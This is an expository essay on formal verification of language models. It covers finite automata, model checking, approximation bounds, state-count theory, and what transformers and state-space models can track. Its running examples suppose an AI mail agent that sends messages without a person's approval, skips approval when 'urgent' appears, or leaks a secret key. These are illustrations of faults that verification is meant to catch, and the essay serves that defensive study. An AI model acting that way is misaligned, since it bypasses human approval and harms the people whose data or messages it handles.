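# Which behaviors of language models resist finite abstraction

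## Finite abstractions and what they are for

A finite abstraction of a language model is a machine with finitely many states, built to preserve one stated behavior of the model and drop everything else. If the machine is small enough, a computer can check every state, which nobody can do with the model itself. Hardware engineers have used the same method for decades to find errors in circuits and communication protocols. Whether it works for a language model depends on which behavior one wants to preserve.

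### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text, the context, and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an illustration from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives its highest probabilities to "all" (0.44) and "the" (0.33). To write text, the program picks one token, adds it to the context and runs again. If it picks "all", it then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Each token therefore depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written since.

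The next token can be picked by different rules. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different texts on different runs. This matters for verification because a model that behaves well under greedy decoding may still have some probability of behaving badly under sampling.

Models also differ in what they keep between one token and the next. A transformer, the design that Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, describe as the current industry standard, stores a representation of every token in the context and goes over the whole store again for each new one. The store grows as the text grows, up to the context window, which is the largest number of tokens the model can read at once. A state-space model instead carries a state of fixed size, a list of numbers that it updates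 as each token arrives. In Mamba-2, an earlier model of this type, the update is

h_t = α_t h_{t−1} + γ_t B_t x_t

Here h_t is the state after token t and x_t is the new input. The factor α_t lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old state carries over, while γ_t B_t sets how the new input enters the state. Because α_t, γ_t and B_t all depend on the current token, the model can keep its state through filler and overwrite it when an important token arrives. The model cannot look up information again once the state has lost it.

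Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* compares the transformer to a database and the state-space model to a brain. Like a person, a state-space model cannot recite a phone book after reading it once. Many recent large models mix layers of both types.

A model with a fixed-size state is in a sense a finite machine, since computers store numbers with finitely many bits. But finiteness alone is of little use here because the number of possible states is so large. A state of 64 numbers with 16 bits each can take 2^1024 different values, and the states of real models contain far more than 64 numbers.

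### Automata, regular languages and Markov chains

A finite automaton is a machine that reads symbols one at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of finitely many. A fixed table gives the next state for each state and symbol. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it ends in one of them. A set of strings is a regular language if some finite automaton accepts exactly those strings. If two inputs lead an automaton to the same state, it behaves identically on whatever follows.

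Suppose an AI agent, meaning a language model that acts by calling software tools, handles outgoing mail. It may call "send" only after a person has issued "approve", and one approval lasts for the rest of the task. An automaton for this rule needs three states: unapproved, approved and violated. It starts in unapproved. From there, "approve" leads to approved, "send" leads to violated, and any other action changes nothing. Once the automaton is in approved or violated, it stays there. A sequence passes if it ends in unapproved or approved, which are the accepting states. The sequence "ask, approve, send" therefore passes, while "ask, send, approve" fails because the automaton is already in violated when the approval comes.

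Rules of this form are common in the literature on agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, gives the example of an agent that must not access data in any state where it has not authenticated itself.

A Markov chain is also a finite set of states, but with a fixed probability for each move from one state to the next. It suits language models because their output is random. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) treats every possible beginning of a text as a state and takes the probability of each move directly from the model. For a large model, the complete chain has far too many states to list.

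### Model checking on the mail agent

Model checking means deciding by exhaustive computation whether a finite model satisfies a formal specification. Here "model" means the finite machine, not a language model. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009), the lecture that followed their Turing Award for founding the field, describes the ingredients: a language for specifications, a way of encoding the system as a state machine, and a search through all its states. If the specification fails, most checkers also return a counterexample, which is a run of the machine that shows how it fails.

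The automaton above captures the rule, but the checker also needs a machine for what the agent actually does. Suppose the agent starts in drafting. When it finishes the message, it asks for approval and moves to pending. If a person approves, the agent moves to ready, sends the message and is done. If the request times out, the agent moves to retry, where it can ask again and return to pending. It can also send from retry because of an oversight in its design.

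The checker runs the agent and the rule side by side and records every pair of states it reaches. With five agent states and three rule states, there are at most fifteen pairs. Starting from (drafting, unapproved), the search reaches six pairs, including (done, violated). The path to that pair, "ask, timeout, send", is the counterexample.

With the faulty move removed, the checker searches again, reaches five pairs, finds no violation and stops. This search checks infinitely many runs for violations, because requests can time out any number of times before somebody answers, and every such run passes only through those five pairs.

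"No send before approve" is a safety property, a technical term for a property that requires that nothing bad ever happens. Clarke and colleagues contrast safety with liveness, which requires that something good eventually happens. The repaired agent fails the liveness property "every message eventually goes out" because its requests might keep timing out forever.

If we add probabilities to the moves, the same machine becomes a Markov chain, and we can calculate the probability of a violation. Suppose 10% of requests time out and the faulty agent, once in retry, sends 2% of the time and otherwise asks again. The probability p of a violation then satisfies p = 0.1 × (0.02 + 0.98p), so p is about 0.0022, or one task in 450.

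### Over-approximation and under-approximation

The mail agent is small enough to check directly. Anyone checking a larger system has to simplify it first, and what they can conclude from the result depends on whether the simplification adds or removes possible behaviors.

An over-approximation contains every behavior the system has, and possibly others. If we merge the repaired agent's retry and ready states, the merged state has the moves of both, so the smaller machine can ask for approval, time out and then send, which the repaired agent never does. A checker will then report a spurious violation. Merging retry with drafting avoids this problem because the agent's only move in either state is to ask for approval.

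Clarke and colleagues give three conditions that make merging safe in this direction. The start state must map to the start state, every move of the real system must have a counterpart in the small machine, and states that merge must agree on the facts the specification mentions. If a property of the form "on all runs, such and such holds" is then true of the small machine, it is also true of the real system. The converse fails, as the spurious violation shows. In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues give a procedure for handling such violations. They replay the counterexample on the real system, and if the counterexample does not work there, they split the state that caused it and check again. After three rounds of splitting, they found a subtle error in a Fujitsu chip design that their checker had been unable to handle whole.

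An under-approximation contains only behaviors the system has, but may omit some. Suppose an engineer builds a machine from logs of the faulty agent, taken on days when somebody always approved in time. The machine has no retry state, so the checker passes it even though the agent is faulty. Any violation found in an under-approximation is real, but finding none proves nothing about the behaviors it omits.

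So only an over-approximation can prove, by itself, that something bad never happens. An abstraction that leaves out some behaviors can still limit how likely a violation is, if its builder records how much probability is missing. Spieker and colleagues studied a small transformer that plans manufacturing steps for machine parts, where shaping has to come before finishing. Their chain drops low-probability continuations but records how much probability it dropped. The true chance of a violation is then at most the chance in the chain plus the dropped amount. For the version with the most training data, they found no misordered plan in the chain, and the dropped amount averaged 2.6%. The average chance of misordering is therefore at most 2.6%, which is a useful bound but doesn't prove that misordering never happens.

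### Why anyone wants this for alignment

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Much of the evidence about whether a model does so comes from running it on many inputs and looking at the outputs. This kind of testing covers only a sample of the model's behaviors, while a proof about a faithful finite abstraction of the model covers all of them, including rare ones and ones no tester thought to provoke.

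The faulty mail agent shows how large the gap can be. A tester who ran it on 100 tasks would have about an 80% chance of seeing no violation. The manufacturing planner is a real example. Trained on 15% of the data, it got every part in the held-out test set right, yet it still put over 9% of its probability on outputs that greedy decoding never selects. A version trained on only 1% of the data could start a plan with a grinding step, before any shaping. The most probable such run had a probability of 0.35%, and greedy decoding would never have produced it.

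Errors are more serious in agents because some of their actions cannot be undone. Dantas and colleagues mention unauthorized payments and wrong medication recommendations. They also found no existing method that is sound, complete and scalable while preserving the meaning of the original requirement and keeping the agent useful.

Part of the difficulty is specifying what to prove. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, observes that defining exactly when a picture shows a dog is so hard that anyone who could do it would probably not need the neural network. "The agent is honest" is similarly hard to define, so the natural place to start is with rules that can be stated exactly, such as "The agent never sends before approval."

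A surrogate is a finite abstraction that somebody has built from a model and analyses in its place. It is faithful if it agrees with the model on the stated behavior, over a stated set of inputs, within a stated error. This is often manageable for hardware, because engineers can generate an exact finite machine from the circuit description. A language model's weights come from training and don't provide such a description. Tools for building surrogates exist. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts small state machines from records of agents at work, and *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues, 2026) applies automata learning to agents' strategies. But a proof about a surrogate applies to the model only if the two agree, and a machine built from records of past runs can initially miss behavior that did not occur in those runs, just as testing can.

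### Three ways a behavior can resist

The question is which behaviors of a language model a finite machine can preserve when the machine must be both faithful and compact, meaning small enough to store and check in practice. Behaviors can resist finite abstraction in three ways. The distinction matters because a bigger computer may help when the machine is too large, but not when no finite machine exists.

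Change the mail rule so that each approval covers one message and people can approve in advance. A machine for this rule has to keep the number of unused approvals, and that number has no upper limit, so no finite machine will do. (Any actual computer runs out of memory at some point. The claim is about the rule over inputs of every length.)

Suppose an agent may send only the exact text that a person approved. A finite machine can check this rule if messages have limited length, but it has to remember the approved text until the agent sends the message. With 50 tokens per message and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^235 possible messages, and the machine needs a separate state for each.

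In other cases a small machine exists and is nearly right at every step, but its error grows with the length of the output. If the machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of differing from the model at each token, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a thousand tokens is 63%.

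## Stating the behavior and counting the states it needs

A surrogate can be faithful for one purpose and useless for another. Before asking whether one exists, an engineer has to settle four questions:

- What must the machine reproduce: the model's exact output, the probability of each output, or only whether the output breaks a certain rule?
- Which inputs count: all possible inputs, or inputs as they occur in actual use?
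- How long can the texts get?
- Does the limit on the error apply to every single input, or to the average?

### One rule under different requirements

If tasks can be any length, no finite-state machine can check the mail rule with one approval per message, because it would have to count the unused approvals, and their number can grow without limit.

If each task is limited to 20 actions, an agent with ten unused approvals has taken at least ten actions to collect them and has at most ten left. It can no longer break the rule, so the machine can stop counting at ten. The machine needs eleven states for the counts from zero to ten and one for a violation. For tasks of up to 10,000 actions, the same reasoning gives 5,002 states, which a computer can still check easily.

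Suppose instead that tasks can have any length, but 99.9% of them never involve more than three unused approvals at once. A machine that counts to three and ignores any further approvals has only five states, and it judges at least 99.9% of tasks correctly. Because it can undercount approvals but never overcount them, it reports some false violations but never misses a real one. It is still unsuitable when every task must be judged correctly.

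These machines track only the rule. A machine that reproduced the agent's messages word for word would have to distinguish any two prompts that lead to different messages, and tracking the approvals would add little to its size.

### Measuring the error

Theorists have long studied approximations that are correct on most inputs. Eisman and Ravikumar, for example, ask how well a finite automaton can recognize a non-regular language by this standard. The answer depends heavily on which inputs one averages over.

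*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example based on a variant of Connect-4. Two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. If each column can hold 1,000 disks, a faithful machine has to store how full each column is, which takes about 10^21 states. A one-state machine that treats every column as legal stores none of this, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of board positions because most positions have no full column. Over a complete game, it will almost certainly try to put a disk into a full column. A safety rule usually concerns the complete run, so next-step accuracy is the wrong measure for it.

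*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) uses the ℓ1 distance to compare probabilities. This is the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the probability that the model gives a text and the probability that the machine gives it. If the sum is at most ε, the model and the machine differ by at most ε/2 on the probability of any event. With ε = 0.02, if the machine breaks a rule in 0.1% of its runs, the model breaks it in at most 1.1%. That bound may be good enough for a spelling rule, but it is too loose to show that violations stay below one in a million.

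### The objection that every model is already finite

A deployed model has a finite vocabulary and a finite context window, so one could object that it is already a finite machine and that none of its behaviors can resist finite abstraction.

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) work this idea out in detail in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*. Let T be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and K the number of tokens that fit in the window. The states of the chain are all texts of up to K tokens. From a text shorter than K, the chain adds one token, with the probability that the model gives that token. From a text of exactly K tokens, it also drops the oldest token. The model's next-token probabilities depend only on what is in the window, so the chain reproduces the model exactly.

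The number of states is T + T² + … + T^K, or roughly T^K. A toy model with two tokens (T = 2) and a window of three (K = 3) has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and Zekri and colleagues could fill in its whole table of transition probabilities by prompting it with every possible text. Each state has T possible successors, so the table has about T^(K+1) nonzero entries. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, the table would have about 10^9632 nonzero entries, while the training data had about 5 × 10^11 tokens.

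Current models are much further out of reach. According to NVIDIA (2026), the open model Qwen3.5 has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. The Decoder's *MiniMax M3* reports a context window of one million tokens for another open model. A model with that vocabulary and window would have about 10^5,395,000 states, a number that would take about 1,800 pages to write out.

So the objection is correct, but it doesn't help anyone verify a model, because no model checker can go through that many states. Testing from the outside has the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues note that a checker that sees only inputs and outputs has to try every text up to the length limit in the worst case.

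Markov chain theory can sometimes answer questions without listing states. Zekri and colleagues prove that the chain settles into a unique long-run distribution, and they bound how long this takes. But their bound depends on the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. Since there are T^K full windows, this probability is at most 1/T^K, so the bound becomes informative only after more than T^K tokens.

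Discarding information can make a chain smaller. In *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026) approximate a language model by a chain in which the next token depends only on the current one. This chain needs one state per token in the vocabulary, or about 10^5. They acknowledge that in practice the next token depends on many earlier ones, but the approximation is adequate for analyzing how a model can learn new words. It would not work for the mail rule, because the current token rarely shows whether somebody approved the message a page earlier.

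### Agents that store state outside the window

The objection also assumes that the system's entire memory is in the window, which is false for many agents. When a task outgrows the window, a program around the model must select the text the model sees next. Cui, Wei and He (2026) show in *Position* that what the system can compute depends more on this program than on the model.

If the program replaces old text with a summary of limited length, the whole system is still a finite machine, though the bound on its number of states grows exponentially with its working memory. Such a system cannot decide whether two strings of arbitrary length are equal. If the program instead keeps all the text in a queue, gives the model the front of the queue and adds each new token at the back, the queue grows with the input. With a suitable model, this system can do anything that a computer with memory proportional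 to its input can do, even if the model's window holds only two tokens. If the model can read and write unlimited external memory, the system is Turing-complete, meaning that it can in principle carry out any computation.

*Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) gives a similar ranking. A model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite-state machine. An agent that works through nested sub-tasks also has a stack, a memory in which it can reach only the most recent item. Letting the agent look up its own past work makes it Turing-complete, but only if the lookup can depend on more than the text currently in its context.

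A real disk is also finite, but one gigabyte of storage multiplies the number of possible states by 2^8,000,000,000. The model's own state count, though enormous, is therefore too low for an agent with files.

Many papers prove that transformers are Turing-complete without any external memory. Cui and colleagues point out that these proofs let the context window or the numerical precision grow with the input. The proofs therefore describe a series of ever larger models, and a single deployed model is at most one of them.

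### Counting with distinguishable prefixes

Verification depends on the number of states the stated behavior needs, which can be far smaller than T^K. A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 gives this number exactly.

Two prefixes are distinguishable if some continuation makes exactly one of them acceptable. *Notes on State Minimization* (Trevisan and Williams, 2017) illustrates this with the binary strings whose second-to-last symbol is 1. The prefixes 00 and 01 are distinguishable because adding a 0 turns them into 000 and 010, and only 010 has a 1 in the second-to-last place.

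A correct machine must be in different states after two distinguishable prefixes. If it were in the same state after both, it would also be in the same state after the continuation that distinguishes them, and would give both texts the same verdict, which would be wrong for one of them. If every pair of prefixes in a set is distinguishable, a correct machine therefore needs at least as many states as the set has members. The prefixes 00, 01, 10 and 11 form such a set, so a correct machine for the example needs at least four states.

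This number of states is also enough, by the same theorem. Two prefixes belong to the same group if no continuation distinguishes them, and the machine has one state per group. When it reads a symbol, it moves from the group of the old prefix to the group of the longer one. The next state depends only on the current state and the symbol, because two prefixes that agree on every continuation still agree after both gain the same symbol. The smallest correct machine therefore has as many states as there are groups, and no finite machine is correct if there are infinitely many groups.

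Consider the rule that a single approval must come before any sending, and the prefixes "ask", "approve" and "send". A next action of "send" is allowed after "approve" but violates the rule after "ask". The prefix "send" already violates the rule, so it differs from the other two. The rule therefore needs at least three states, and its three-state automaton is the smallest possible, regardless of the size of the agent's context window.

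This count is for a machine that checks a record of actions for violations of the rule. A machine that predicts what the agent will do may need many more states. Suppose the agent has a flaw and skips the approval whenever the word "urgent" has appeared somewhere in the mail. To predict the agent correctly, the machine also has to store whether "urgent" has appeared, although the rule doesn't depend on it. We can work out the count for a rule on paper, but the count for an agent depends on the weights it learned in training. Vafa and colleagues derive tests for trained models from the same theorem.

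*Regularity as seen by Alice and Bob* (Bojańczyk, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the criterion in terms of communication. A text is cut in two, Alice gets the beginning and Bob gets the rest, and together they have to decide whether the whole text is acceptable. A finite automaton for the behavior exists exactly if some fixed number of bits is always enough, no matter how long the text is or where it is cut. If the rule is that the text must have even length, Alice only has to send one bit, telling Bob whether her part has even length. Even if Alice and Bob could solve problems that no computer can solve, a fixed number of bits would still let them decide only the regular languages.

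We can quickly estimate a machine's size by counting the bits someone needs to know about the beginning of a text to judge any possible ending. If b bits are enough, the smallest machine has at most 2^b states, so each additional bit can double the number of states.

Once a machine exists, a computer can also reduce it to the smallest equivalent machine. The procedure that Trevisan and Williams describe starts with two groups, the accepting and the rejecting states. It splits a group whenever some symbol leads two of its members into different groups, and it stops when no group splits. For a machine with n states, this takes at most n − 1 rounds.

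### A secret that the engineer knows

Suppose a model must never print a particular 128-bit key, written as 128 zeros and ones, and the engineer knows the key in advance. The machine reads the output and stores only the length of the longest stretch at the end of the output so far that matches the beginning of the key.

For the key 1011, the number is 3 after the output 101. If the next symbol is 1, the key is complete and the machine reports a violation. If the next symbol is 0, the output ends in 1010, and the number falls only to 2, because the last two symbols, 10, could still be the start of the key.

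For the 128-bit key, the number runs from 0 to 128, so 129 states are enough. All 129 are needed because any two beginnings of the key with different lengths are distinguishable. Adding the symbols that the longer beginning lacks completes the key, while adding the same symbols to the shorter one gives a text of fewer than 128 symbols, which cannot contain the key. Each of the 129 beginnings, including the empty one and the complete key, therefore needs its own state.

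A machine that only has to be right on average over random texts needs just one state, but the verdict it should give depends on the length of the text. In a random text of 1,000 binary digits, the chance of finding the key is below 10^-35, so a machine that always answers "no leak" is almost never wrong. For very long texts, a machine that always answers "leak" is almost never wrong, because almost all sufficiently long random texts contain the key. This follows from a fact that *Measure-Theoretic Aspects of Star-Free and Group Languages* (2025) notes, that the strings containing a given word have density one. Both machines are useless for security, because a model that has seen the key does not produce random digits.

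The count of 129 states covers only the literal key, but a model could also print the key backwards or in hexadecimal. If the engineer lists the forbidden forms, string matching still works and needs at most one state for each symbol in the listed forms, plus one. The rule "never reveal the key in any form" doesn't specify the forms, so the states it needs can't be counted until someone makes the rule more precise.

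### A secret that arrives in the prompt

Now suppose the engineer doesn't know the key, because each user supplies one in the prompt. The machine reads the prompt and then the output, and must report a violation if the output contains that key.

Suppose two prompts contain different keys, A and B, and the model prints A in both cases. This is a violation only if the prompt contained A, because A has the same length as B and differs from it. Any two keys are therefore distinguishable, so the machine needs at least 2^128 states, or about 3.4 × 10^38. In terms of Alice and Bob, Alice has to send Bob the entire key.

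One can build a finite machine for this behavior by including the 129-state matcher for every possible key and letting the prompt select the right one, but that machine is far too large. If users can choose keys of any length, no finite machine exists.

An ordinary program can easily enforce the rule during a single run by keeping the key in 16 bytes of memory and comparing the output with it. Checking all runs in advance, one state at a time, is difficult because those 16 bytes can take 2^128 values.

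An engineer can avoid this by changing what the surrogate has to do. If the surrogate covers only prompts with one particular test key, the matcher again needs just 129 states, but the result doesn't apply to other keys. The engineer can also choose a stricter rule, such as "never print 128 binary digits in a row". This also takes 129 states, because the machine only has to count how many digits have come in a row. A model that obeys the stricter rule never prints anyone's key in binary, but the rule also forbids harmless strings of digits.

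### Delegation to any depth

Some agents delegate parts of their work to other agents, which can delegate in turn. Suppose every delegated task has to report back before the task that created it can finish. If there is only one kind of task, the record is a sequence of "delegate" and "report" events that have to match up like opening and closing brackets.

Lecture notes from UMass give the argument for brackets. Three closing brackets complete the text after three opening brackets, but leave one open after four. Any two different numbers of opening brackets can be distinguished this way, so there are infinitely many distinguishable prefixes, and no finite machine can check delegation to every depth.

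A limit on the depth makes the machine finite. If there is only one kind of task, the machine only has to count the open tasks, but with several kinds it has to store the whole list of open tasks in order, because each report must match the kind of task that is open. For ten kinds of task and a maximum depth of 20, there are more than 10^20 such lists, and any two of them are distinguishable. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) describes the same exponential growth for grammars, the rule systems that linguists use for nested sentences. The paper's construction avoids this growth by having a deep transformer process the nesting level by level. A transformer of moderate size can therefore implement some behaviors that need a huge automaton.

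Approximation is of limited help here. If an agent can delegate to any depth and always nests correctly, an over-approximation of it has to accept every balanced sequence. *Asymptotic Approximation by Regular Languages* (2020) proves that if a finite automaton does this, the share of all sequences it accepts doesn't shrink to zero as the sequences get longer. Any sequence can occur inside a balanced one, with enough openings before it and enough closings after it, so the automaton can't exclude any pattern. Balanced sequences make up 1.6% of all sequences of length 20, and that share falls toward zero as length increases, so nearly all the long sequences the automaton accepts are wrong.

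For a deployed agent, the practical solution is to set a low cap on the depth. With ten kinds of task and a cap of three, the machine needs 1,112 states, including one for violations.

### When the behavior is a probability

The counts so far are for yes-or-no verdicts, but grouping prefixes also works for richer outputs. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, each transformer has a unique smallest machine that emits an output at every step, and that this machine's states are groups of equivalent prefixes.

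For probabilistic behavior, *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) puts two histories in the same group if every possible future has the same probability after both. It proves that no other grouping of histories predicts the future better than these groups, called causal states, and that any grouping that predicts equally well needs at least as much memory, measured as the average uncertainty about the current state, in bits. A process that receives a random 128-bit key and later repeats it has to store 128 bits in the meantime.

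The number of causal states can be infinite, and it depends on how far ahead one wants to predict. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that if only the next L symbols matter, a machine can merge histories whose futures differ only after those L symbols.

Exact equality is too strict for a language model because two different prompts will hardly ever lead to identical probabilities, so almost every prompt would get its own state. A usable count needs a tolerance, which complicates the theory because prompt A can be within the tolerance of B, and B within the tolerance of C, while A and C are too far apart to merge. Several equally small machines may then group the prompts differently.

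Another way to count states uses the Hankel matrix, a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every continuation. Each entry is the value of the text formed by the prefix followed by the continuation. For a yes-or-no rule, the entries are ones and zeros. Indistinguishable prefixes have identical rows, so the number of different rows is the number of states in the Myhill-Nerode theorem.

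If the entries are probabilities or other numbers, the useful quantity is the rank, which is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums produce all the others. A weighted automaton carries one number for each of its states and, when it reads a symbol, updates these numbers with a matrix fixed for that symbol. *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case* (2022) states the classical result of Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974) that if the rank is a finite number n, the smallest weighted automaton for the behavior has n states.

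"State" means something different here, and text length is an example. Prefixes of different lengths give different totals with any continuation, so there are infinitely many different rows. But each entry is the length of the prefix plus the length of the continuation, so every row is a combination of two rows, one that contains only ones and one that lists the lengths of the continuations. The rank is therefore 2. The corresponding automaton carries the number 1 and the length so far. It has two states in the weighted sense, but the length can take infinitely many values, so a model checker cannot go through them all.

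This matters for a result about real language models. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built tables of this kind from logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. The tables had up to 10,000 histories and as many futures, and tables of low rank approximated them well for a wide range of models. The researchers could also generate a coherent continuation of a prompt by querying the model only on unrelated or nonsensical prompts and combining the results.

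A low rank doesn't mean that a language model has few states. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) defines a model of logit rank d as one for which no table of its logits, however large, has a rank above d. Golowich and colleagues prove that models with exactly low logit rank are equivalent to a simple recurrent network, which keeps a short vector of numbers, updates it with a linear map that depends on the current token, and converts the result into probabilities. They also show that such a network can copy its input. A network that can copy any 128-bit key has to be in a different state after each of the 2^128 keys, however few numbers its vector contains. In addition, Golowich and colleagues measured the error of the low-rank approximation as an average over sampled texts, so the error could still be large on rare texts.

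## What transformers and state-space models can track

The number of states a rule needs depends only on the rule, but a model's behavior also depends on whether its architecture can follow the rule. If it can't, a surrogate only has to reproduce the model's mistakes, not the rule. Theorists have worked out which rules transformers and state-space models can follow on inputs of every length. The answers depend on easily overlooked details, above all how precisely the model stores its numbers.

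### Four versions of the mail rule

Some rules are harder for a language model than others because of how each new action changes what the model has to remember. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes four levels, which correspond to four ways a program can set a variable. Each level has a version of the mail rule.

Under the original rule, one approval lasts for the rest of the task, so the rule's automaton never returns to a state it has left.

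If people can withdraw an approval, the automaton can move back and forth between approved and unapproved states. Its state depends only on the most recent "approve" or "withdraw", as with a variable that a program overwrites.

Suppose a single button replaces both actions, turning permission on if it is off and off if it is on. The agent may send only after an odd number of presses. Deciding whether a count is odd or even is called the parity problem. A program does something similar when it adds to a variable and keeps only the remainder after division by some number.

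Finally, suppose an approved draft is in one of five folders, and each action swaps the contents of two folders. The agent may send only from the folder that holds the draft. The order of the swaps matters. If the draft starts in folder 1, swapping folders 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 moves it to folder 3, while the reverse order moves it to folder 2. Combining swaps in sequence is called composing permutations.

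These levels come from a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965. They proved that any finite automaton can be built as a chain of simple components, each of which reads the input and the states of the components before it. An automaton that needs only overwritable memories recognizes a star-free language. Parity also needs a modular counter. Automata that need only such memories and counters are called soluble. An automaton that tracks swaps among the contents of three or four folders is soluble, but one that tracks swaps among five is not.

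A rule's level has little to do with its number of states. An automaton can track the draft in the five folders with five states. The rule that a model must never repeat a 128-bit key from its prompt is star-free, but an automaton needs at least 2^128 states to check it.

### Attention with rounded numbers

A transformer collects information from earlier tokens through attention. At each position, it gives every earlier position a weight and takes a weighted average of what it has stored there. Real models compute the weights with the softmax function, which in exact arithmetic gives every position a positive weight. Theorists often study a simpler version, hard attention, which puts all the weight on the single best match.

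Yang and colleagues proved that hard-attention transformers with fixed precision, where the number of bits per number doesn't grow with the input, recognize exactly the star-free languages. Li and Cotterell (2025) proved in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* that fixed-precision transformers with softmax attention are weaker. These transformers recognize exactly the languages whose smallest automaton never returns to a state it has left. They can follow the original mail rule, but not the version in which people can withdraw an approval.

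The weakness comes from rounding. Suppose the smallest positive number a model can store is 0.001, and it rounds anything below half of that to zero. If "approve" has occurred 3,000 times and the model spreads its attention evenly over those positions, each gets a weight of 1/3,000. That rounds to zero, so the model detects no approval.

Li and Cotterell get around this with a second attention layer. In the example, attention works for up to 2,000 approvals. The first layer marks the second through the 2,001st approvals, then stops because its weights vanish. At most 2,000 approvals are marked, so the second layer can reliably detect whether there are any. If there has been only one approval, the first layer detects it directly. The transformer can therefore detect whether something has ever happened, but it cannot always determine which of two recurring events happened last.

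Their main theorem covers transformers without position encodings, the extra inputs that give each token's place in the text. It also depends on the order in which the computer adds and rounds. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark*, a different order lets softmax attention recognize some more languages, all still star-free.

### Recurrent networks and state-space models

A recurrent network updates a state of fixed size with every token. If its update rule is flexible enough, it can store an automaton's current state and compute the next one, as Liu, Ash and colleagues point out in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022). At fixed precision, the network's state has only finitely many possible values, so it cannot do more than a finite automaton can. Sufficiently flexible recurrent networks with fixed precision therefore recognize exactly the regular languages.

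State-space models are recurrent networks with a restricted update. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, compare several restrictions. A diagonal model multiplies each number in its state by a separate non-negative factor, which may depend on the current token. The Mamba-2 update described earlier is diagonal. At fixed precision, diagonal models can recognize every star-free language but not parity.

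When a one-layer model receives the same token repeatedly, every step multiplies each number in its state by a fixed factor and adds a fixed amount, so each number only rises, only falls or stays the same. Because it has finitely many possible values, it must eventually stop changing. From then on, the model gives the same answer after n tokens as after n + 1, although one of these counts is even and the other odd. With several layers, the argument applies to each layer in turn.

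This proof assumes that a number too large for the format stays at the format's largest value. If it wrapped around to zero instead, a counter with 256 values would keep counting modulo 256, and its last bit would give the parity. Alsmann and colleagues also show that a model applying the same matrix at every step can track whether its position in the text is odd or even, because that matrix can rotate the state through a cycle.

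Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer in some recent hybrid models, has a more flexible update. Its state is a matrix S:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

The vector k_t picks out a direction in the state, β_t sets how much of the old content in that direction to remove, v_t is the new content, and α_t can shrink the whole state. With β_t = 1, the layer replaces all the old content in that direction, which is enough to track approvals that people can withdraw. With β_t = 2 and no new content, it multiplies the old content in that direction by −1. A button press can then flip a sign that gives the parity. For a suitable k_t, the same operation swaps two rows of the matrix, as an action in the folder example swaps the contents of two folders.

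Fixed-precision Gated DeltaNet recognizes exactly the regular languages if β_t can go up to 2, and at least all star-free languages if β_t can only go up to 1. An earlier proof ruled out parity with the limit of 1, but it assumed exact arithmetic. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives a construction that solves parity when all numbers are multiples of 1/25, and it works only because of the rounding.

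| Model | Number format | What it can recognize |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, hard attention | Fixed precision | Exactly the star-free languages |
| Transformer, softmax attention | Fixed precision | Exactly the languages whose smallest automaton never returns to a state it has left |
| Transformer, softmax attention | Fixed precision except inside attention | Some but not all star-free languages, and some non-regular languages that need counting |
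| Diagonal state-space model | Fixed precision | All star-free languages, but not parity |
| Diagonal state-space model | Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | All star-free languages, and some non-regular languages that need counting |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | Fixed precision | Exactly the regular languages |

### At fixed precision, every one of these models is finite-state

Every model in the table that uses fixed precision throughout recognizes only regular languages, so for each one there is a finite automaton that gives the same verdict on every text, however long. This is a stronger statement than the earlier one about context windows, which relied on limiting how much a model can read.

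At fixed precision, a recurrent network is clearly finite-state because its memory has a fixed size. A transformer's memory grows with the text because it stores something for every token, but it is still finite-state because rounding limits the information it can retrieve from that memory. Suppose attention computes a weighted average by adding terms from left to right, rounding after each addition, and dividing at the end. It needs two running totals, one for the weighted values and one for the weights. Each has only finitely many possible values, so an automaton can store both. The weights depend on the current position's query, but at fixed precision there are only finitely many possible queries. The automaton can therefore store a separate pair of totals for each query, and do the same for every layer.

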